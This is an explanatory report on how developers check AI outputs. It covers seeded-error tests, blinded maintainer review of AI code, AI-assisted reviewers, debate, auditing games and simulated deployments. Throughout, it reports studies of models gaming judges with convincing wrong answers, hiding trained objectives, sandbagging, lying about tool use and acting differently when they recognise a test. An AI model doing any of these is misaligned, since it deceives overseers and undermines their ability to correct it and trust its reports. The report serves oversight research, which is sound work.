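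The researchers discarded planted errors that a viewer could not have checked from the video, which left 26. The experts disagreed with 44% of these. They caught 51% of the AI's scores that were too high and 40% of those that were too low. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, which were the largest the scale allowed.

The experts also disagreed with 10% of the AI's accurate scores. A catch rate means little without this false alarm rate, because a reviewer who objects to everything catches every error. When errors are rare, even a 10% false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real catches. If 5% of 1,000 scores were wrong, experts like these would object to 22 of the 50 wrong scores and 95 of the 950 accurate ones, so only about a fifth of their objections would be justified.

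Dong and colleagues are more positive, stressing that experts could tell bad scores from good ones. Given one planted error and one accurate score, an expert's agreement ratings would rank the accurate one higher 77% of the time. The two results are compatible because many experts doubted a planted score, but not enough to count as disagreeing. Organisers who collect agreement ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts can use these doubts by sending the least trusted items to a second reviewer.

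The experts revised only 21% of their own scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing an accurate score. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that people often recognise a bad output without acting on it. But the experts had already scored each video, so an expert who rejected the AI's score had no reason to change their own.

Seeded errors measure how well reviewers detect errors like the seeded ones. Dong and colleagues kept only errors that a viewer could check, so experts might well catch fewer of the errors that occur naturally. The method is especially likely to overstate how well reviewers do when the model was trained on human approval, because that training has largely removed the blunders that raters would have marked down. If the organiser plants such blunders, reviewers are tested on the wrong errors. She can make the planted errors more like the remaining ones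 by reusing real errors that earlier reviewers approved.

### Blind review of AI-written code

For its blinded study of AI output, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a shared software project. They came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents try to fix real problems in existing software and automatic tests score the fixes.

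The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 written by people, without knowing who had written each one. The projects had already accepted all 47 human changes, so these served as known correct items mixed in with the rest. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes.

Without this baseline, a reader might have blamed every rejection on the AI. The models scored about 35 points higher on the automatic tests than they did with the maintainers. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. This narrowed the gap to about 24 points. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

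The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human changes. Their true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, so the model that scores 50% could score from 42% to 62%. METR's error margins don't account for this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human changes, which would have weakened the blinding for the items that set the baseline.

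METR recorded the main reason for each rejection, which an approval rate would not show. Some rejections were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, while others were for breaking other parts of the software or failing to fix the problem. The developer of a coding model needs to distinguish these because a clumsy but working change and a broken one call for different training.

In METR's study, human approval was stricter than the automatic score. The maintainers knew their projects well and reviewed code much as they would at work, although they could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. So human approval is not always easier to fool than an automatic score. But METR did not test whether the maintainers accepted faulty changes, so it's unknown how many approved changes contained errors they had missed.

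METR warns against treating the result as a fair comparison between people and AI, because each model had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, as human contributors usually can. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the acceptance rates are out of date for current models.

### Cost and the search for correct answers

At ten minutes per answer, the 800 verdicts in the tenancy study would take about 133 hours, somewhat less than the 150 hours of human work in Wen and colleagues' study. The gold labels would take another 400 hours if each of the two lawyers spent half an hour on every question. A developer who trains a new version every week can't repeat all of this work each time, though she can reuse the labels as long as the law doesn't change and the questions stay out of the training data.

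Small improvements take far more judgements to detect. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) calculated that detecting a one-point difference between two translation systems would take at least 10,000 judgements, even from ideal raters. At ten minutes each, that would be nearly 1,700 hours. A full study therefore makes most sense when the developer has changed what the training rewards, or before a major release.

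For some tasks, nobody can supply reliable gold labels. A panel of experts is a common substitute, but its members may all miss the same error. One video in Dong and colleagues' study wrongly placed DNA copying in the first phase of cell division, when it happens before division starts. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, so a gold label based on their consensus would have been wrong. The AI judge caught the mistake.

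Automatic tests sometimes accept wrong solutions and reject valid ones. METR's maintainers found changes that passed the tests without fixing the problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes tests that were written for one specific change and reject other valid solutions.

Wrong gold labels can make a better model look more misleading. Suppose that 10 of the 107 answers labelled wrong are in fact right, because the new model has found something the lawyers missed. If advisers approve 80% of right answers and 29.6% of wrong ones, the measured false positive rate will be 34%. The developer would conclude that the model's errors had become more convincing, although some of them weren't errors. This will happen more often as models overtake the experts who write the labels. To guard against this, the developer can have a lawyer re-examine both the "wrong" answers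 that advisers approved and a sample of the rest, without knowing which are which.

### Whose judgement the results describe

The results apply only to people like the evaluators. METR's four maintainers covered three of the benchmark's twelve projects. In the tenancy study, the advisers' false positive rate is weak evidence of the rate among tenants, who know less law and may want a particular answer.

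The advisers' results also reveal little about how well the developer judges answers. To find out whether she can trust her own spot checks, she and her colleagues should judge some of the shuffled answers under the same conditions as the advisers. This takes little extra work once the gold labels exist, and it would give her a direct estimate of the detection probability to replace the one assumed in the earlier calculations.

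Another team repeating the same study may also get a different result. Dong and colleagues measured how closely their experts agreed when scoring the videos, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.38 when the experts worked alone and 0.50 after they had seen the AI's scores, but some of that rise may come from everyone having looked at the same numbers. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate computer-written text, cites a review of ten years of work in which almost all studies failed tests of reliability.

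Poor reporting makes it hard to find out why results differ. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) looked at computational linguistics conference papers in which people evaluated long texts. About half described the instructions given to evaluators, 9% reported statistical measures, and none used a power calculation to choose the sample size. The number of evaluators was missing from 23% of the papers, and among the rest the most common number was three, followed by two. With so few people, one lenient evaluator can decide the result, and a reader who doesn't know the instructions can't tell whether "good" meant accurate or pleasant to read.

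Even a flawless human study does not show why a model became more convincing. Wen and colleagues blinded their evaluators and had sound gold labels, yet the critique on ICLR Blogposts later found that the training code had withheld most of each story from the reading model. The evaluators' verdicts on its answers were still valid, and would have been reason enough not to release that model. But a developer who relied on them alone might have given up on human feedback instead of fixing the code. Finding the cause requires inspecting what the model and the reward model received during training, then training again with the suspected fault removed.

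## AI-assisted review, planted flaws and simulated deployment

Most developers can't spend hundreds of hours on a blinded study before every release, but they can still do better than reading a few outputs. They can give reviewers an AI assistant to help them recognise errors. They can test their review process on a model with a flaw they already know about, to see whether the reviewers find it. Or they can have the new model reply to thousands of real conversations, which gives them a larger and more typical sample than the prompts they would type themselves.

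### Assistants that share the model's mistakes

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested two kinds of AI assistance on 3,957 questions that resemble the work of overseeing AI. In 35,613 judgements, 416 people assessed whether a claim was true, whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a chatbot was lying. Three people answered each question alone, and three answered it with each kind of assistance. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's verdict.

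One assistant used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to suggest three answers in random order, each with a short reason. The other used Google's Gemini to split a question into smaller ones, answer the ones it was confident about and leave the rest to the person. The researchers also had each model answer every question alone, so they could look separately at the questions it got wrong.

| Assistance | Accuracy on all questions, without and with | Accuracy where the model was wrong, without and with | Change where the model was right |
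|---|---|---|---|
| Three suggested answers (Sonnet) | 62.5%, 61.7% | 36.7%, 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5%, 64.5% | 36.2%, 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people with assistance corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Sonnet got about 347 of every 1,000 questions wrong. People working alone answered 127 of those correctly, while people who saw its suggestions answered about 71 correctly. People with assistance also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans in one set of detailed plans for AI agents: 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the method, compared with 89.7% without help.

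Shi and colleagues do not claim that the assistance caused these changes. They collected each condition in a separate study, and their records do not establish that participants were randomly assigned. They also sorted the questions by the answers the models gave on their own, but a model may have suggested something different when assisting. For example, on two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting.

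Still, the details fit the idea that people adopted the models' mistakes. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked a suggestion seldom picked the right one (11% of the time in a set of questions about lying models). They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so something about the wrong answer or its explanation must have appealed to them. Gemini was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but in a set of questions about different cultures it filled in 96% of the smaller questions, and most people only had to look over its answers.

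People working alone were a useful check because their errors were less correlated with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's errors were with Gemini's (0.60). If someone could always tell whether to trust the unaided people or Sonnet, accuracy would reach 78.0%, but nobody has found a reliable way to tell. The researchers tried 260 combinations of model, confidence measure and data set, and even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points worse than using only the more accurate source.

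### Why assistance helped law students

In a randomised experiment, an AI assistant made reviewers faster and more accurate. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in which the defendant never responds and the court can rule for the creditor by default. Staff at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes checking each case file, which averages 55 pages, against more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers built an assistant that marks whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the passages that support its answer. The software shows a quotation only if it finds it in the original file.

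The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Those who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time.

One reason the results differ from Shi's is that this assistant was right much more often. Its accuracy ranged from 87% to 98% across seven requirements, while Shi and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that models often get wrong. Sonnet's suggestions added 7.3 points where the model was right and cost 16.1 points where it was wrong. For a model that is right a share a of the time, the overall change would therefore be

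change in accuracy = 7.3a − 16.1(1 − a)

With Sonnet's accuracy of 65.3%, this gives a loss of 0.8 points, as in the table. The change becomes positive once the assistant's accuracy, a, exceeds 69%. At 93%, the average accuracy of the legal assistant, the gain would be 5.6 points, close to what Worledge and colleagues measured. The match is partly luck, because the two studies had little in common. But the calculation shows that people can lose nearly half their ability to correct an assistant's errors and still become more accurate overall.

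The law students did lose some of that ability. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few that students without it had avoided. To learn whether assistance helps reviewers, a developer should therefore measure their accuracy separately on the outputs the assistant gets wrong.

The quotations probably helped too, because checking a date that someone has already found is faster than searching 55 pages for it. Errors fell most on requirements that involved such searches. The drop was 62% when students had to confirm the balance of the debt, but only 5% when they had to compare the creditor's request with the original complaint.

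The assistant also helped students find some real defects. In 18 reviews, the creditor had asked for more than the complaint allowed. Students working alone rejected 61% of these requests, and students with the assistant rejected 94%. For 19 problems with the debtor's address, the rejection rate was 68% without the assistant and 63% with it, a difference of one case. Two other requirements had no defects in the sample, so they provide no evidence about catching errors.

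A reviewer checking a model's answer about tax law has no such file to search. Even when sources exist, a model can quote them accurately but selectively, as in the Belphins example from Wen and colleagues' study.

### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared different forms of assistance on a single task, which gives better evidence about what matters than comparing two unrelated studies. People checked whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. An AI checker that could search the web judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly on its own, compared with 75.1% for the average person. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3%.

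The researchers used the checker's verdicts on sentences where its confidence was high and had people judge the other 280, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. They then tried ten forms of assistance on those 280. People relied too much on the checker when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. Showing them only its search results and selected evidence improved their accuracy where the checker was right without reducing it where the checker was wrong, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

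The evidence stopped helping as people got better at the task, and assistance that included a verdict made them less accurate. So a developer can't test an assistant once and assume it will keep helping the same reviewers. Reviewers may also grow complacent if the assistant is usually right.

This division of work can also miss the errors that remain after training on approval. People see only the sentences that the checker is unsure about, so no person will look at a wrong answer that is convincing enough for the checker to pass with confidence. Also sending reviewers a random sample of the confident verdicts would at least show how often this happens.

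For spot checks, the results support using an assistant that finds sources but doesn't give its opinion, at least until the reviewer has written down her own.

### Critics and debate

Other assistants only look for faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that people who worked with CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise programs, described the bugs in a program much more completely than people working alone. The assisted reviewers also raised more trivial complaints and reported more bugs that did not exist, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself. A reviewer who can run the program can quickly dismiss an invented bug, so the more complete reviews may be worth the extra false reports. False reports are a bigger problem in subjects where checking a complaint takes as long as checking the answer.

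In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less about the subject decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology. They chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 made three short arguments each. People chose the right answer 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

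The advantage of debate is less certain than the 16-point rise suggests. The people who read debates happened to start ten points lower than those who had an adviser. They finished nine points above the adviser group, a gap that could be due to chance with groups of roughly 90 and 80 people. Even after reading a debate, they did only slightly better than a coin toss.

When the researchers combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy reached 65.3%. Letting people talk before a final verdict did not improve accuracy. Among AI judges, a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

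Developers can also add a critic to training, so that the model learns fewer convincing errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its solutions correct. Its accuracy soon fell while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In another version of the experiment, the model also learned to criticise its own solutions, and the judge read the criticism before deciding. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and held up as training continued.

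In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, though this also removed some useful detail. The judge was a model and the problems had definite answers, so it is uncertain how well the method would protect human raters on open questions.

### Testing a review on a model with a known flaw

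Seeded errors show whether reviewers notice individual bad outputs. To test whether a review can uncover a general tendency, researchers use an auditing game, in which they train the tendency into a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit its reward and conceal that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated this model found the hidden objective. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) mixed altered models with harmless decoys. Reviewers classified only one of five models correctly at first, and two of five once they could also train the models.

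Human teams are hard to recruit and can't repeat a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's interests, in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which produced 56 models, and trained every model not to admit to its behaviour.

In each run, the agent could chat with a model and usually had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows the results for some of the tools. In the three most successful set-ups, a second model wrote many varied prompts for the agent.

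| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and choosing the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, and transcripts of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, and altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

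Chat alone, the closest match to a spot check, failed in almost two thirds of the runs, even though the agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. A developer reading a new model's outputs usually doesn't know whether it has a hidden flaw or what kind to look for.

Conversation worked well for detecting habits that appear in ordinary replies. The agent reliably noticed flattery and self-promotion, and in 60 of 64 runs it found that a model showed unusually strong concern for animals. But it identified models that agreed with users who were wrong in only 17 of 64 runs, perhaps because this habit may take several exchanges to show. When the agent could read the automated conversations, which were longer, it found the habit in 41 of 64 runs. It then did worse on other behaviours because it spent less time questioning the models itself.

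Some models misbehaved only with certain people. One kind gave nothing but praise to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this in conversation because it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. When a tool had these models write the user's messages, the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with one version and 14 of 16 with another. Having a model imitate its users could also help in the therapy simulation, where only the developer could know which clue triggered the harmful advice.

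The agent sometimes misread evidence that pointed to the answer. Summaries of the automated conversations described one model becoming more enthusiastic with every message, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy. Tools that examine a model's internal activity produced so much irrelevant material that the agent often pursued false leads. With the models that were easiest to investigate, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the hardest models, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 additional tools than with chat alone.

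All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the agent would flag a model without one. A developer who wants to test her own spot check should mix altered and unaltered models, hide which is which from her reviewers, and count how many of each they flag.

### How planted flaws differ from accidental ones

A review that finds planted flaws may still miss accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internal activity in ways researchers can read, so planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that emerge more gradually. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes a simpler way to detect a false belief that researchers have planted by training a model on invented documents. Asking the model whether it holds any surprising beliefs often reveals the planted one, because the documents tend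 to present it as surprising. That question would not expose a mistake the model picked up by accident.

A planted flaw can also be too weak for a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, so a reviewer who found nothing wrong with one of the other six might have been right.

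The kind of flaw matters even more when the concern is convincing wrong answers. Most of the AuditBench behaviours are habits or attitudes. A reader can recognise flattery without knowing the subject, but has to check a statistic to discover that it was invented. A better test would plant the flaw through the reward, much as happened in Wen and colleagues' reading task. A developer could train a small model on the approval of raters who can't see the source, use gold labels to confirm that its wrong answers have become more convincing, and then ask colleagues whether they would release it.

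### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Even skilled reviewers will miss a fault that never appears in their sample. Williams and colleagues, whose ChatGPT study supplied the earlier figures on rare faults, tested a way to get a much larger and more realistic sample before release. They call it deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

1. Draw conversations at random from recent use of the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
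2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the instructions for the graders, which are language models that decide whether a reply shows a particular fault. Use them to measure how common each fault is. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

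The developer no longer has to imagine what people will ask, and step 5 lets her check how wrong her forecasts were. Williams and colleagues applied the method to four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed the company to use their data, so the forecasts apply best to the remaining traffic.

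### How accurate the forecasts were

When a behaviour's rate changed at least 1.5-fold between one model and the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate rose or fell 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Of the 13 changes that both methods could predict, the simulation got 12 right and the existing tests got 7. The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

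The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied widely in quality, as a selection of them shows. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
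| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, the simulation did not beat a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although Williams and colleagues had predicted it would. The simulation came closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its errors on some of the others were large. The simple forecast was hard to beat for the many rates that barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation came closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed at least 1.5-fold, so it is most useful after training that changes the model's behaviour a lot.

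After GPT-5.4's release, the team improved the simulation and revised its forecasts for the model, but it froze them before looking at the real rates.

The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", the researchers' name for passing off sums done in the browser as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation also predicted that the fault would almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

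To find the cause of the error, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply again to openings from its own real conversations. Most of the error remained even though the model and the users' questions were now the same as in real use, so it came mainly from differences between the simulation and ChatGPT itself. The researchers suspect the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and have since fixed this. Without such differences, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

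A spot check can go wrong for the same reason. If a developer tests a model without its usual browser, she won't see how it misuses the browser, however many outputs she reads.

The simulation can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers detected it when they later ran their audit on a simulated release of that model. This is only one example, and the fault was a relatively common one.

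Agents that write and run programs are harder to simulate, because they change files and send requests to other systems. Letting an untested model do this for real could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed a detector, also a language model, pairs of real and simulated transcripts and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing. When the simulator didn't have the extra material, the detector made this mistake only 11.6% of the time.

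Smaller developers and outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to show roughly which faults are common.

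### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from usual, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues had copies of GPT-5.2 read transcripts of the same model's work and decide whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. They mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests and labelled a similar share of simulated conversations as tests.

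In many of these mistaken cases, people were asking for help with schoolwork or informally trying out the model. A spot check is much like an informal try-out, so a developer's own prompts may also look like a test.

A model that can recognise a test may not do so, and may not change its behaviour if it does. The researchers therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for signs of both. In tests of whether it would deceive or cheat, the model wrote that someone was evaluating it in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A separate model that read the reasoning judged that such thoughts influenced the model's decisions more often in those tests than in the simulation. These measurements depend on the model writing down what it has noticed.

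A developer can use part of this method in an ordinary spot check. If she draws her twenty openings at random from real conversations instead of making them up, the model is less likely to treat them as a test, and the openings will cover subjects she would not have thought of.

### Faults that the graders miss

In the detection formula, simulating a release raises n, the number of outputs, and makes p, the share with a fault, more realistic. It does not improve d, the chance of recognising a faulty output, which now depends on the graders.

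Checking the forecast after release doesn't solve this, because the same graders measure both rates. Suppose a fault occurs in 1,000 of every 100,000 replies, and the graders recognise 5% of cases. They will count about 50 cases per 100,000 replies both in the simulation and after release, so the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is 20 times higher.

Many of the graders look for signs of dishonesty in the model's written reasoning. For example, they count a fact as fabricated only if the model presents it as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is false. A model that makes an honest mistake leaves no such sign, and none of the 20 categories covers plain factual errors. A model might also stop writing such thoughts down, as happened in Google's training run with the misplaced penalty. Fabrication would then seem to become rarer both in the simulation and in real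 use, even if the model fabricated as often as before.

Some faults are obvious to anyone, such as a model claiming to own a dog, and graders hardly need the reasoning to catch them. To catch a wrong answer that reads well, a grader needs the correct answer or a way to work it out, just as a human reviewer does.

The developer can find out how many errors her graders miss by getting gold labels for a random sample of the replies that passed. If 300 such replies contain no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of missed errors. If 30 of the 300 are wrong, then about one in ten of all the replies that passed is wrong, and she can seed her next test of the reviewers with those 30 real errors.
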